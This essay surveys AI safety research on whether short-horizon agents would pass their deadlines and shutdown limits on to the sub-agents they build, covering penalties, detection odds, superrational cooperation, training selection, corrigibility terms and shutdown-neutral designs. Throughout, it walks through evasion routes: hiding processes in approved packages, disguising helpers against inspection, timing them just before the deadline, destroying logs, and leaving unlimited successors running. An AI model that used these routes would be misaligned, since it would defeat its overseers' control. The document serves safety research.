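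A separate term, "collection", covers an agent and all the agents that act under authority derived from it. This distinguishes an agent's origin from the authority it acts under, so the inheritance rule can set a different kind of limit for each. A replicant should stop running by its creator's deadline, while an agent that already existed can keep running but should stop doing the creator's work by then.

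*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) supports treating the second case differently. It defines an agent's user as the human or AI who first requests its services, so a chatbot that calls on another agent with specialised medical knowledge is a user of that agent. It would be absurd to shut down the medical agent for everybody because one chatbot's session had ended.

The proposal also contains a way to end the work without ending the agent. Each sub-agent receives a credential, a digital proof of what it may do, derived from the credential of the agent that delegated to it. For replicants, the responsible organisation can set how long the credential is valid. If a similar limit applied to the market-watching agent, its permission to use the firm's account could expire at midnight while it continued to serve its other customers. But an expired credential stops only work that needs it.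 The market-watching agent could still publish the daily forecasts that the bank-balance agent had asked for, which don't require access to the account.

Blycha and colleagues see a precedent in the common-law rule that an agent may not pass on its authority without the principal's express or implied permission. The rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on. AI agents aren't agents in law, so the rule doesn't govern them, but Blycha and colleagues argue that its rationale may apply even more strongly to AI, because an AI can create sub-agents faster than any principal could review them.

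Neither kind of limit works for a persuasive article. Once it is public, there is no process to stop or permission to withdraw, and readers may act on it for years. Like the ten-year loan in the earlier example, it is a lasting effect of the agent's work that a rule about deadlines doesn't cover. But some texts work as programs. A document could instruct any AI agent that opens it to start a trading program, and an agent might obey without a person deciding anything. The rule should count writing such a document as creating the trading program. Otherwise, a creator could avoid its own deadline by leaving instructions for another agent.

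### Broad definitions and ordinary work

Suppose an engineer asks a coding assistant, whose session ends at five o'clock, to write a payroll program. If Critch and Krueger's account of creation is extended from AI systems to all software, the assistant has subserviently created the program. The inheritance rule would require the program to stop at five, before it had processed any payments. The same would apply to a website or a nightly backup, so a rule this broad would prevent the assistant from doing most of what people want it to do.

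Critch and Krueger also suggest a stricter approach, designing AI systems that never create descendants, so that nothing needs to be inherited. They consider this easier than making a purpose heritable because it involves fewer steps and concepts. But it would rule out the normal operation of *OpenSage* and *EffGen*, where agents handle large tasks by creating sub-agents.

A narrow definition doesn't interrupt this work, but its failures are harder to see. Someone will complain if the payroll program stops at five, but a copy on an unrecorded server, and anything that copy starts, may go unnoticed. Blycha and colleagues accept that a register has this limit. None of their mechanisms would prevent an agent from copying an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, onto hardware outside the registered population. Registered banks and other businesses could refuse to deal with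 the copy, which would reduce what it could obtain but wouldn't stop it running.

This difference favours starting with a broad definition and letting people make exceptions. The rule would cover every process that the agent's actions start, directly or through a tool, unless a person takes responsibility for it. An engineer who reviews and installs the payroll program would then count as its creator and decide how long it runs. The assistant could still start test runs on its own, but those would have to end by five. The approval is the weak point, because people who receive hundreds of requests a day will start to approve them without checking. An agent looking for the easiest way around its deadline could also hide a second process inside a package that the engineer was going to approve anyway.

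As an alternative, Armstrong proposed limiting subagents' influence without defining what a subagent is. "Reduced impact" methods aim to stop an AI from having much effect on the world, whether directly or through subagents. They don't forbid it to create subagents or require it to destroy them. He warned that if the definition of "not having much influence" had holes, any remaining subagents could still cause trouble. He thought the most promising version was an AI with a motive to make itself undetectable in the future, since it would have to erase every trace of its existence, presumably including its subagents. That could suit an agent that only has to answer a question, but not the coding assistant, which has to leave a working payroll program behind.

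## Whether a short-horizon agent has any reason to comply

Defining the inheritance rule precisely doesn't make an agent follow it. The bank-balance agent's objective includes only tonight's balance, not the rule. The agent will put a time limit on a successor only if the balance at midnight would be higher with the limit than without it.

### The indifference argument

There is a simple argument that such an agent will leave the limit out. It has three premises:

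1. The agent chooses whatever gives its objective the highest expected value, and that objective gives no weight to anything after the deadline.
2. Until the deadline, a successor does the same work with or without a limit, so the limit affects only what happens afterwards.
3. Adding the limit uses some time, money or computing power before the deadline.

Given the first two premises, the limit has no value to the agent, and by the third, including it uses some resources. The agent therefore omits it, even if including it would take only one second. Soares and colleagues' construction agent omitted the halting code from its heavy machinery for a similar reason. In that case, a correction term in the objective, rather than a short horizon, cancelled the value of stoppable machinery.

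An agent that is indifferent to what happens after its horizon isn't trying to keep its successor running, so it would add the time limit for any payment above the cost of adding it. An agent that cares about next year's balance would demand far more, because a successor that trades all year could be worth a great deal to it. A short horizon therefore reduces the payment needed for compliance, but the agent still has to be paid.

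In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion from a more general starting point. He argues that whatever an AI's motivation, creating subagents that share it is almost always a good idea, and once they exist the AI has no motive to shut them down. Even an AI motivated to shut itself down has no reason to extend this to its subagents. He adds that corrigibility doesn't help, because a corrigible agent has no current desire to create subagents that would obey its future preferences. For example, the bank-balance agent might accept a change of deadline from midnight to noon, but it would have had no reason that morning to build helpers that would accept it too.

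Whether the third premise holds depends on the agent's tools. If the software gives every new process its creator's deadline automatically, removing the deadline takes extra work, so the same indifference favours compliance. An exact copy of an agent whose deadline is a calendar date also has the same deadline. Producing a version with the same skills but no deadline might require retraining, which is much more work than copying. If neither option takes any work, the outcome depends on how the agent breaks ties.

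The second premise fails if other people respond to the limit before the deadline. A firm could fine the agent for building a helper with no time limit, or a customer could pay more for a helper that is certain to stop.

### How large a penalty has to be

An illustrative example, not taken from a published source, shows what a fine would have to achieve. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for its task if it builds its helper without a time limit, and 98 if it adds one. The agent then leaves the limit out.

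Now suppose the firm deducts a penalty of $F$ points if it finds an unlimited helper before the deadline, and finds one with probability $p$. Without the limit, the agent expects $100 - pF$. It complies only if

$$98 > 100 - pF, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad pF > 2 .$$

A helper that will outlast the deadline may also earn extra points before it. The agent could spend the afternoon selling a year of market reports, which customers would buy only from a helper that will still be running next month. If these sales bring in 5 points by midnight, the agent expects $105 - pF$ without the limit, so $pF$ must exceed 7 for compliance to be the better choice. In general, the expected penalty must exceed the points lost to the limit plus the extra points a lasting helper earns before the deadline.

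| Chance of detection before the deadline | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must exceed if a lasting helper earns 5 more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 7 |
| 50% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 20 | 70 |
| 1% | 200 | 700 |

The firm may be unable to impose the larger penalties. If the most it can do is take away everything the agent has earned, $F$ is at most 100 in the simple case, and the chance of detection must be above 2%. With the extra 5 points, the firm can take 105, but the chance of detection must be above 6.7%.

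A penalty after the deadline has no effect, however large it is. If the firm discovers the helper at nine the next morning and deducts a million points, the agent's objective doesn't count the deduction. An agent that discounts the future gradually would give the penalty some weight, but perhaps very little. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 459 steps away counts for about 1% of its size, so $pF$ would have to exceed roughly 200 instead of 2.

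Deterrence weakens just before the deadline because the firm must detect the helper by then. Suppose the firm inspects the agent's processes at one random moment in every hour. If the agent starts an unlimited helper at ten to midnight, the last inspection has a one-in-six chance of finding it, so the penalty must exceed 12. If the agent starts the helper at one minute to midnight, the chance falls to one in sixty and the penalty must exceed 120. A check before the helper starts would avoid this problem.

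The agent can also change the chance of detection. Suppose the penalty is 20 points and the firm finds half of all unlimited helpers. Evading the limit then loses the agent 10 points on average, while complying loses it 2, so it complies. But if it can spend 1 point on a disguise that cuts detection to 2%, evading loses it only 1.4 points on average, and it prefers to evade. To be sure of compliance, the firm has to ensure that evading with any available disguise would lose the agent more points than complying.

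The agent gains nothing if the helper survives until morning, so it has no reason to put effort into concealment that only matters after midnight. Operators who look the next day may therefore find the helper easily and stop it, although they can no longer deter the agent that built it. But a disguise the agent created to get past the evening's inspections could still be working in the morning.

### Whether the agent would fear its successor

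A short-horizon agent might also comply to protect itself. This idea comes up in a debate about agents that seek their own shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Operators would put barriers in its way and remove them once it had completed useful tasks. If it became capable enough to get past the barriers on its own, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm.

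In an online discussion of the proposal, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern objected that a shutdown-seeking AI wasn't much help if it predictably produced versions of itself without that goal. It might even create them to help bring about its own shutdown. Goldstein replied that an AI creating a successor would worry about the same alignment problems as people do, such as the difficulty of getting a powerful system to pursue its maker's intended goal, and so would make the successor shutdown-seeking for the same reasons. Gwern answered that nothing in the AI's goal referred to other AIs, and asked why it should care what the new AI did if the new AI was not itself.

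The published paper develops Goldstein's reply in a footnote. Suppose the operators promise to shut an AI down once it has produced enough paperclips, and it considers building specialised subagents to speed up production. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to worry that a subagent could fail to learn the right goal, or could pursue it in an undesirable way. A shutdown goal is a way of making an agent safe whatever its task, so they think the AI might well give its subagents one.

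Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes the fullest case that an AI has reason to fear building a more capable one. He argues that it is in much the same position as humanity. In his example, a paperclip-making AI builds a stronger system to collect the world's steel, and the stronger system starts dismantling the hardware its creator runs on. Giving the new system a copy of the creator's goal may not help. If each system gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two become rivals for materials, and the more capable one has a reason to eliminate the other.

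This answers part of Gwern's question. An AI has reason to care what another AI does if that AI can interfere with its goal. But for the bank-balance agent, that reason ends at midnight. If a helper might steal from the account at 3 p.m., the agent should test the helper, restrict its access or decide not to build it, but the agent loses nothing if the helper empties the account at 3 a.m. the next day. The agent only has reason to prevent the afternoon theft, and a limit that takes effect at midnight doesn't protect against it.

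The fear does give the bank-balance agent a reason of its own to impose a different restriction, which is to keep the helper's horizon of concern short. A helper whose objective is next year's balance might spend tonight's cash on investments that pay off in the spring, which would directly harm the agent's objective. But the agent has no such reason to make the helper stop running, because a script that maximises each day's balance separately, every day for ten years, would serve the agent's objective well.

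Whether a shutdown-seeking AI would see its successors as a threat depends on its exact goal. If it wants to stay off permanently, a successor that might restart it next year threatens that goal, so it has some reason to control what happens after it stops. But an AI with that goal has a long time horizon. If it only wants to be shut down once, it has no interest in what the successor does after that.

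Even an AI that fears its successor needn't give it a time limit or a shutdown goal. It might be simpler to build a narrow tool that is too weak to threaten it. A trading script that follows fixed rules, for example, raises no alignment worry and can still run for years. Not every AI would be afraid, either. Salib accepts that an AI could be able to build improved AIs without being able to recognise that they might be dangerous. He thinks the two abilities are more likely to arrive in the other order, and that AIs which did recognise the danger could cooperate to resist an arms race. But a single unafraid AI could still break an inheritance rule by building a successor with no time limit.

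A shutdown-seeking AI could even have a reason to break the rule. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, warns that before switching itself off, such an AI might create several powerful AIs to make sure the shutdown succeeded. Those AIs could only confirm the shutdown by running after their creator had stopped, so they would need a later deadline than their creator's.

Gwern's objection also depended on what counts as "itself". The creator might compress, retrain or combine copies of its own model, and he doubted there was any fact about which of the results were still the same AI. An AI that counted all of them as itself would have a reason to make sure they stopped. But Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI that believed it was identical to every copy and similar version might try to destroy the whole world to be certain that all of itself was permanently off. Designers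 who alter an agent's objective to include its successors therefore have to be careful about how far the agent will go to stop them.

### Cooperation between one day's agent and the next

So far, the agent has considered only what its choice would cause, but it might also consider what its choice implies about similar agents. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives the agent +1 reward in the current episode but reduces the reward in the next episode by 10. A myopic agent seems bound to press it.

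However, the agent in each episode has a predecessor that faced the same choice and probably reasoned in the same way. If every agent in the line presses, each one gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 because of its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If none of them presses, each gets 0. An agent that expects its predecessor to have matched its own decision therefore does better by 9 if it refrains, even though it gives no weight to the next episode. This kind of reasoning is called superrationality. (The post once writes that such agents might "press the button" where its argument needs them not to press.)

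The same reasoning applies to time limits. Suppose the firm starts a new bank-balance agent every morning, and a helper with no time limit left over from the day before interferes and lowers the new agent's score by 10 points. Using the earlier figures, each agent gets 98 if they all limit their helpers and 90 if none do. Superrational agents would therefore comply even without a penalty. The first agent has no predecessor, so it gains nothing by complying, but it may comply anyway if it isn't sure it is the first.

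The result reverses if the leftover helper is useful. Suppose it earns the next day's agent 10 points instead of losing it 10. Each agent then gets 110 if none of them limits its helper and 98 if they all do. Superrational agents would leave the helpers running, and would even give up as many as 12 points each to do so. Cooperation between successive agents increases the later agents' balances, which may have nothing to do with why the firm wanted a deadline.

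Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason like this. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. Yesterday's agent has already pressed or refrained, so pressing today gains 1 either way. Evidential decision theory also counts what an action is evidence for, and functional decision theory treats the choice as the output of a way of reasoning that similar agents share. Conitzer suggests that under the last two theories, a shutdown-seeking AI may well conclude that it should help similar AIs to be shut down, because that makes them more likely to do the same for it. This could give a creator a reason to stop successors that closely resemble it, but not a simple script or a successor with a different goal. Conitzer regards the behaviour as a risk, because the AI would act on the outside world just before it shut down. He suggests that a goal of shutting down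 "without outside help from other AIs" might prevent this. That wording would also remove the creator's reason to stop successors.

The same issue arises in a dispute about trading agents. Suppose a firm deploys a fresh copy of an agent each morning and scores it on that day's return. Some argue that the copies have an incentive to coordinate, because today's agent makes more money if yesterday's agent set up a profitable trade for it. Opponents answer that yesterday's agent is scored before the benefit arrives, and that today's agent has no way to reward it.

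Supporters of coordination compare an agent that tries to maximise each day's return in isolation with one that acts as though it cared about ten days of returns and expected a fresh copy of itself every morning. Over a hundred days, the second agent will probably earn a higher average daily return, because each copy inherits favourable conditions from the last. Training that rewards daily returns might therefore produce the second agent. Opponents reply that any copy can check what its predecessor left, take the profit and set up nothing for the following day, since the predecessor has shut down and can't withdraw the benefit.

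Cooperation would be more stable if only copies that kept the arrangement going received the benefit. A script that runs overnight could enforce this, for example by handing over a profitable position only to an agent that first prepares a similar one for the next day. That script would be a successor that outlasts its creator, so the agents could enforce their cooperation by violating the inheritance rule.

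### What training selects

One side of the trading dispute assumes that training adjusts the agent after each day according to that day's result, while the other assumes that training compares whole strategies over many days. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested both kinds of training in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a game that closely resembles the button.

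In the game, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. The researchers trained the agents to count only the current step's reward, so a properly myopic agent should defect. Agents using an ordinary learning algorithm almost always defected.

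The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best-performing 20%. The reward stayed the same, and each learner was still trained to maximise only the current step's reward. But learners in large populations often learned to cooperate with their future selves. The outer loop favoured learners that had done so, because they had higher scores at copying time. A second type of outer loop, which added up rewards over several steps, also produced cooperation, but only if the interval was longer than one step.

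One of the failures occurred without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. They set the agents to ignore all future reward and to pick a random action 10% of the time. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for −½. This made cooperating look better, even though defecting pays more whatever happened last time. The agent therefore behaved as a superrational agent would, but without reasoning about its predecessors.

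In the trading dispute, then, a daily score doesn't determine how the agents will behave. If the firm also reviews its agents every month and replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest, it may select agents that sacrifice some of today's return for tomorrow's. If such an agent finds that lasting helpers improve later balances, it will tend to avoid a time limit. The evidence for this is indirect, since the agents in the game had a single adjustable parameter, or two estimated values in the Q-learning runs, and could not build anything.

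The researchers also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. This brought cooperation down to near the ordinary level in most cases, though it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and a very short interval. It didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendations. A trading firm could similarly move its agents between accounts every night, so that an agent that left a useful helper behind would raise a competitor's score. The agent would then have one less reason to leave the helper running, but it would still have no reason to add a limit.

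### Rewards and penalties from beyond the deadline

An agent that is unsure about its situation may take into account events that would otherwise come too late to matter to it. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives a second version of the button, in which pressing still earns +1 but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. If the agent doesn't know which step it is at, it may be one of the agents that lose points. If it has probability $q$ of being past step 1,000, its expected reward from pressing is $1 - 10q$, so it should refrain if $q$ is more than 10%.

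A similar effect could occur if the bank-balance agent didn't know which day's balance would determine its score. Suppose the firm has restored it from a saved copy, and it thinks there is an even chance that its score depends on tomorrow's balance. If a helper without the limit would reduce tomorrow's balance by 10 points, the agent expects to lose 5 points by leaving the helper running, more than the 2 it would lose by including the limit. If the helper would raise tomorrow's balance, the uncertainty gives the agent a reason to leave the limit out.

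Operators might try to create such uncertainty. Suppose the firm announces that if it finds an unlimited helper the next morning, it will rerun the agent's last afternoon many times in simulation. In each rerun, it will deduct $F$ points before the simulated midnight if the agent leaves out the limit. The real agent can't be punished after its deadline, but it may not know whether it is the real agent. In the simple model, an agent that assigns probability $q$ to being in a rerun complies if $qF$ exceeds 2. With nine reruns for each real afternoon, and no way to tell them apart, $q$ is 0.9 and a penalty of 3 is enough. The reruns would have to be convincing, and the agent would have to believe in advance that the firm would carry them out.

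Early in 2026, AI safety writers were still asking whether agents that seek reward would respond to distant incentives of this kind. It isn't obvious that designers should want them to, because others can make offers too. A rival who would profit from the helper could promise a thousand simulations that reward the agent for leaving the helper's time horizon unlimited. The helper might be able to make the same promise. Similar concerns apply to AIs that are only allowed to answer questions, since a group of them could each contribute a small piece of a more powerful system, expecting it to reward them later. An agent that took all such offers seriously would follow whichever distant party seemed most likely to reward it, and that might not be the firm.

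*Open Problems with Myopia* treats these forms of reasoning as faults to remove. It suggests looking for a "dumb decision theory" whose agents always defect against copies of themselves, always cheat on deals with agents they can't interact with, and never wonder which step they are at. They would also never become or create agents that reason differently. Causal decision theory meets most of these conditions but fails the last one. A causal agent can see that agents with other decision theories get better results in many situations, so it has a reason to become or build one. The last condition is an inheritance rule for a way of reasoning. Like the rule for deadlines, it requires an agent to pass on a restriction that its own objective gives it no reason to preserve.

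A commenter on the post argues that common training methods already push reward-seeking agents towards most of the desired behaviour, because agents that defect in training get more reward. The commenter still worries about uncertainty over simulations, where training may apply little or no pressure, and thinks it would be hard to guarantee that an agent never adopts a different way of reasoning. If training succeeded on every point, the agent would ignore both a rival's offer to reward it in simulation and the firm's threat of reruns. The firm would so again have to detect the unlimited helper and impose its penalty before midnight.

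## Designs that would give the creator a reason to comply

Designers could write a penalty into the agent's own objective, so that building a helper with no time limit lowers the agent's score even if nobody finds the helper. They could also forbid the agent to create anything unlike itself, penalise it for lasting influence of any kind, or train it not to care how long things run. Researchers proposed these ideas for other problems, mostly to do with off-switches. The ideas differ in whether they would produce a shared deadline, an earlier one or none.

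### Penalties for unstoppable successors

Holtman built such a penalty into the agent that runs his simulated car factory. The agent gets a score at every time step and maximises the total, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. The scoring rule depends on whether the public has pressed the button that ends petrol-car production:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_N + g & \text{before the press} \\ R_S + f & \text{just after the press} \\ R_S & \text{from then on} \end{cases}$$

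$R_N$ and $R_S$ are the points for cars described earlier. A petrol car earns 2 before the button press and −2 after it, while an electric car earns 1 throughout. The correction term is $f = V_N - V_S$, where $V_N$ is the total the agent could have expected if nobody had pressed the button and $V_S$ is the total it can expect now that somebody has. Like the correction that Soares and colleagues analysed, $f$ exactly offsets the agent's expected loss from the press. In Holtman's simulations, the agent with this term stopped lobbying at all five levels of lobbying power he compared.

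With $f$ alone, though, the agent doesn't look after anything it will need only after the press. Holtman demonstrates this with a fault that will disable electric-car production at step ten. The agent can prevent the fault at step three by building one car fewer, but it doesn't, and it ends up standing idle. He therefore adds a second term:

$$g = \begin{cases} -10{,}000 & \text{if } V_S < 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

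Here $V_S$ is the total that an agent following $R_S$ could achieve if it took over at that moment. With $g$ in place, the agent gives up the one car and prevents the fault.

The same term affects which helpers the agent builds. In another simulation, the agent can add a second assembly line, run by a sub-agent, that makes only petrol cars, ten per step. The agent can build a sub-agent that stops when it receives a signal or one that never stops, and both cost the same to build.

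| Terms in the agent's objective | Sub-agent it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither $f$ nor $g$ | Stoppable | Yes |
| $f$ only | Either | No |
| $f$ and $g$ | Stoppable | No |
| 90% of $f$, no $g$ | Stoppable | A little |

Holtman's settings explain the third row. After the button press, the main line earns 10 points per step from electric cars, but a second line that never stops loses 20 per step. If ten steps remain, the discounted total is about −65, well below the threshold of 5. A stoppable line loses 20 points only once, because the signal takes one step to arrive. The total is then about +45.

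In the last row, the weaker correction leaves the agent with a little concern for what happens after the press, enough to make it choose the stoppable line but also to make it lobby. A designer who gave the bank-balance agent a slight concern for tomorrow would face a similar trade-off. The agent might take more care over what it left running, but it would also regain some of the long-term motives the short horizon removed.

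The term $g$ has a feature that suits short-horizon agents, which is that it deducts points now for something that would go wrong later. A fine at nine the next morning means nothing to the bank-balance agent, but a similar term could deduct points at noon because a helper is going to be running after midnight. For a deadline $D$ and a penalty $P$, it would be

$$g_D = \begin{cases} -P & \text{if the agent predicts that something it created will run past } D \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

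This variant, which is not Holtman's, would give the successor the same deadline as its creator, and replacing $D$ with $D - m$ would give it an earlier one. Holtman's own term sets no deadline, because a stoppable assembly line runs until somebody sends the stop signal.

The variant depends on the accuracy of the agent's predictions. Holtman's agent predicts perfectly because it runs a copy of the program that simulates its universe. He warns that an agent with an imperfect model of the world has an incentive to exploit the model's errors, unless it also discounts outcomes it is unsure about. An agent under $g_D$ could exploit them by building helpers that its model wrongly expects to stop.

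Holtman's penalty also misses some unstoppable sub-agents, such as his example of one that builds only petrol engines. $R_S$ deducts points only for fully assembled petrol cars, so loose engines incur no penalty after the button press, and none of the four agents in the table has any reason to give the engine builder a stop function. The threshold also misses a line that never stops but makes only four petrol cars per step. That line would lose 8 points per step while the main line earned 10, leaving a total of about 13 over ten steps, so $g$ doesn't apply. A penalty for running too long, instead of for doing damage, would cover both cases, provided the definition of what the agent created includes them.

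Because of cases like the engine builder, Holtman's proof assumes the condition on successors instead of deriving it from the penalty. The assumption is that advanced agents will mostly avoid building unstoppable sub-agents anyway. His reason is that an agent in an unpredictable world can't be sure which sub-goals it will pursue later, so a helper it can stop and redirect is more useful to it. This is plausible for the bank-balance agent's afternoon, when it may well want to move a helper from one market to another. But the agent has no plans for the next day, so it gains nothing from being able to stop the helper then. It will also have switched itself off by then, so nobody could stop a helper that takes orders only from its creator.

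Another of Holtman's suggestions adapts better to deadlines. If agents usually build sub-agents from parts they buy, society could ensure that parts with a built-in stop function are always cheaper than parts without one. The same could apply to parts with a built-in end date. If a server lease that expired at midnight cost less than an open-ended one, the bank-balance agent would choose it to save money. This reverses the premise that including a limit uses resources, and the agent would not need to care about limits.

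A penalty inside the objective must still outweigh whatever the agent could gain by incurring it. Holtman tests this with a fictional "Bribal Cat" that offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the correction term $f$. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. He then added a 10,000-point penalty for any change to the agent's scoring rule, and the agent refused 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. Since a petrol car is worth 2 points, the penalty had raised the necessary bribe by 5,000 cars. A customer who badly wanted a permanent helper could likewise offer the agent enough to outweigh a penalty for leaving out a time limit.

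An even larger penalty causes other problems. Holtman expects that an agent with too large a penalty would devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from remote dangers such as giant meteorites. An attacker could also demand two cars in return for not tampering with the scoring rule, and the agent would hand them over even if the threat was barely credible. Under $g_D$, a rival could make the same demand by threatening to delete the end dates from the agent's helpers.

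### A ban on creating other kinds of agent

A closure condition instead defines a class of agents partly by the requirement that they create only members of the class, so the restriction passes to successors by definition. The fifth and last item on the wish list for a "dumb decision theory" in *Open Problems with Myopia*, described earlier, is a condition of this type. It forbids the agent to turn itself into, or create, an agent that reasons differently.

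Another item is that the agent never accepts a "counterfactual mugging". In the post's example, an agent finds two buttons. One ends the episode and earns it 1 point, while the other takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to the agent from the episode before. Taking the point seems obviously better, unless the agent suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. In that case, it might have to give up the point in order to exist. A creator that screened its successors in this way would end up with successors that served its interests after it had gone, which a time limit is meant to prevent.

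The fifth item doesn't impose a time limit. *Open Problems with Myopia* treats short-sightedness about time as a separate property, so an agent could satisfy all five items and create a successor that also satisfies them and runs for ten years. The list would produce a shared deadline only if it had a sixth item, such as "never create anything that runs past your own deadline", which would be the inheritance rule itself.

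Causal decision theory fails to meet the fifth item, which shows why it isn't enough to add a sixth and expect agents to keep to it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that visibly holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. A causal agent reasons that its choice can't change what is in the closed box, so it takes both, which is the choice the list is meant to produce. The predictor foresaw this and left the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

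Now suppose the causal agent hears about the game a day before the predictor makes its prediction. It can still affect what goes into the closed box, because the predictor will put in the million if the agent turns itself into one that takes only one box, or builds such an agent and sends it to play. The same reasoning that led the causal agent to behave as the list requires in the game now leads it to break the fifth item.

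A deadline can be unstable for the same reason. In the earlier market-report example, customers gave the agent 5 extra points for a helper that would still be running next month. Like the predictor, they rewarded the agent for what its helper would be. An agent could therefore keep its own deadline and still prefer to build a helper without one. A restriction survives from one generation to the next only if the creator loses nothing by passing it on, or if something else makes up the loss.

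Readers of the post were also doubtful. One thought that ensuring agents had a dumb decision theory would probably be about as hard as aligning them. The commenter who doubted that anyone could guarantee the fifth item argued that long-term values seem likely to prevail when an agent reasons for long enough.

The ban's scope is also unclear. A trading script that follows fixed rules has no decision theory. If the script doesn't count as an agent, the ban doesn't stop the bank-balance agent from leaving it running for years. If the ban covers everything that lacks a dumb decision theory, the agent can't write scripts at all.

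### Limits on influence and leaving no trace

Armstrong's reduced-impact approach avoids this question, because it limits what successors do to the world instead of saying which successors are allowed. A simple version, for illustration, compares the world with one in which nobody ever switched the agent on:

$$\text{score} = \text{points for the task} - k \times \text{difference between the two worlds}.$$

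The constant $k$ sets how heavily the agent's influence counts against it. Anything a helper changes adds to the difference.

Such a score doesn't require the helper to stop. Suppose the bank-balance agent builds a small program that records one share price every morning. Running it for a year might change the world enough to lose the agent a tenth of a point, while adding a time limit would lose it 2 points, so the agent would leave the program running. On the other hand, a trading helper could have an enormous impact by causing a market crash at ten to midnight and still stop on time.

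The result also depends on when the designer compares the two worlds. If the comparison takes place at midnight, a dormant program set to wake at 1 a.m. hardly counts, because it is only a small file on a disk. If it takes place a year later, the agent no longer has a short horizon, because its objective depends on events a year away. It may even have a reason to create long-lived helpers to reduce its impact. For example, if the agent's trading today pushed up a share price, it could leave behind a program to bring the price gradually back to where it would have been.

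Armstrong's most promising version, an agent that wants to be undetectable at some future time, gives the agent a stronger reason to stop its helpers. If the agent wants nobody to be able to tell at midnight that it ever existed, a helper still running then would reveal it, and so would the helper's files. The agent must therefore stop the helper early enough to delete everything the helper left. Unlike ordinary reduced impact, this design could give successors an earlier deadline as a by-product.

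But the agent has to remove its own traces as well as its helpers'. It can't delete its last files after it has switched itself off, so if the detection date is later than its own deadline, it has a reason to build a cleaner that keeps running after it shuts down. That cleaner would break the inheritance rule. So would the powerful AIs that Conitzer feared a shutdown-seeking agent might create to confirm its shutdown. And if "undetectable" means undetected by a particular set of instruments, hiding a helper may be easier than stopping it. Either way, the agent would have a reason to destroy the logs the firm would need to check whether the helpers had stopped.

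### Agents that don't care when they shut down

A designer could remove the agent's reason for wanting its successors to last, instead of penalizing the agent for creating them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before the agent shuts down. A POST-agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

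"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. Thornley compares this with choosing ice cream. Someone might always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, but pick at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. The chips improve the mint without creating a preference between it and pistachio. Similarly, no improvement to a short life or a long one, however large, gives a POST-agent a preference between the two.

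This robustness matters because exact indifference is easily upset. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long run in which it makes $1. If it prefers making $2 to making $1 in a long run, it must also prefer the long run with $2 to the short run, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down early. In *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier account of the proposal, Thornley proves that an agent without gaps like the one in the ice-cream example can lack a preference between a given short run and at most one of these two long runs.

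In practice, an agent is never certain when it will shut down, so each of its options is a set of probabilities over outcomes. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them, just as the ice-cream customer wouldn't bribe the seller to change the odds on a wheel of equally acceptable flavours. Together with POST, this gives the condition he calls Neutrality. Suppose the same lengths are possible under options X and Y, even if the probabilities differ. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y given each length, and more given at least one, it always chooses X.

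The earlier account's version is the Timestep Dominance Principle, which compares expected total utilities. Option X timestep-dominates option Y if

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid X, \text{shutdown at } t] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid Y, \text{shutdown at } t]$$

for every step $t$, with a strict inequality for at least one. The agent must then prefer X.

Thornley's example is an agent that wants paperclips and can either allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of resources on resisting it:

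| | Shutdown at step 2 | Shutdown at step 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible lifespan and allows shutdown, because doing so yields one more paperclip in each case. Resisting has the higher expected total only because it makes the longer life more likely, which doesn't matter to the neutral agent.

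### Whose shutdown ends the trajectory

Thornley defines a trajectory as ending when the agent itself shuts down, so a successor that runs for another ten years doesn't make it longer. In the earlier example, the bank-balance agent gets 100 points if it builds its helper without a time limit and 98 if it adds one. Suppose the 2-point gap is the same no matter when the firm switches the agent off. Leaving out the limit is then better for every trajectory length, so neutrality requires the agent to leave it out.

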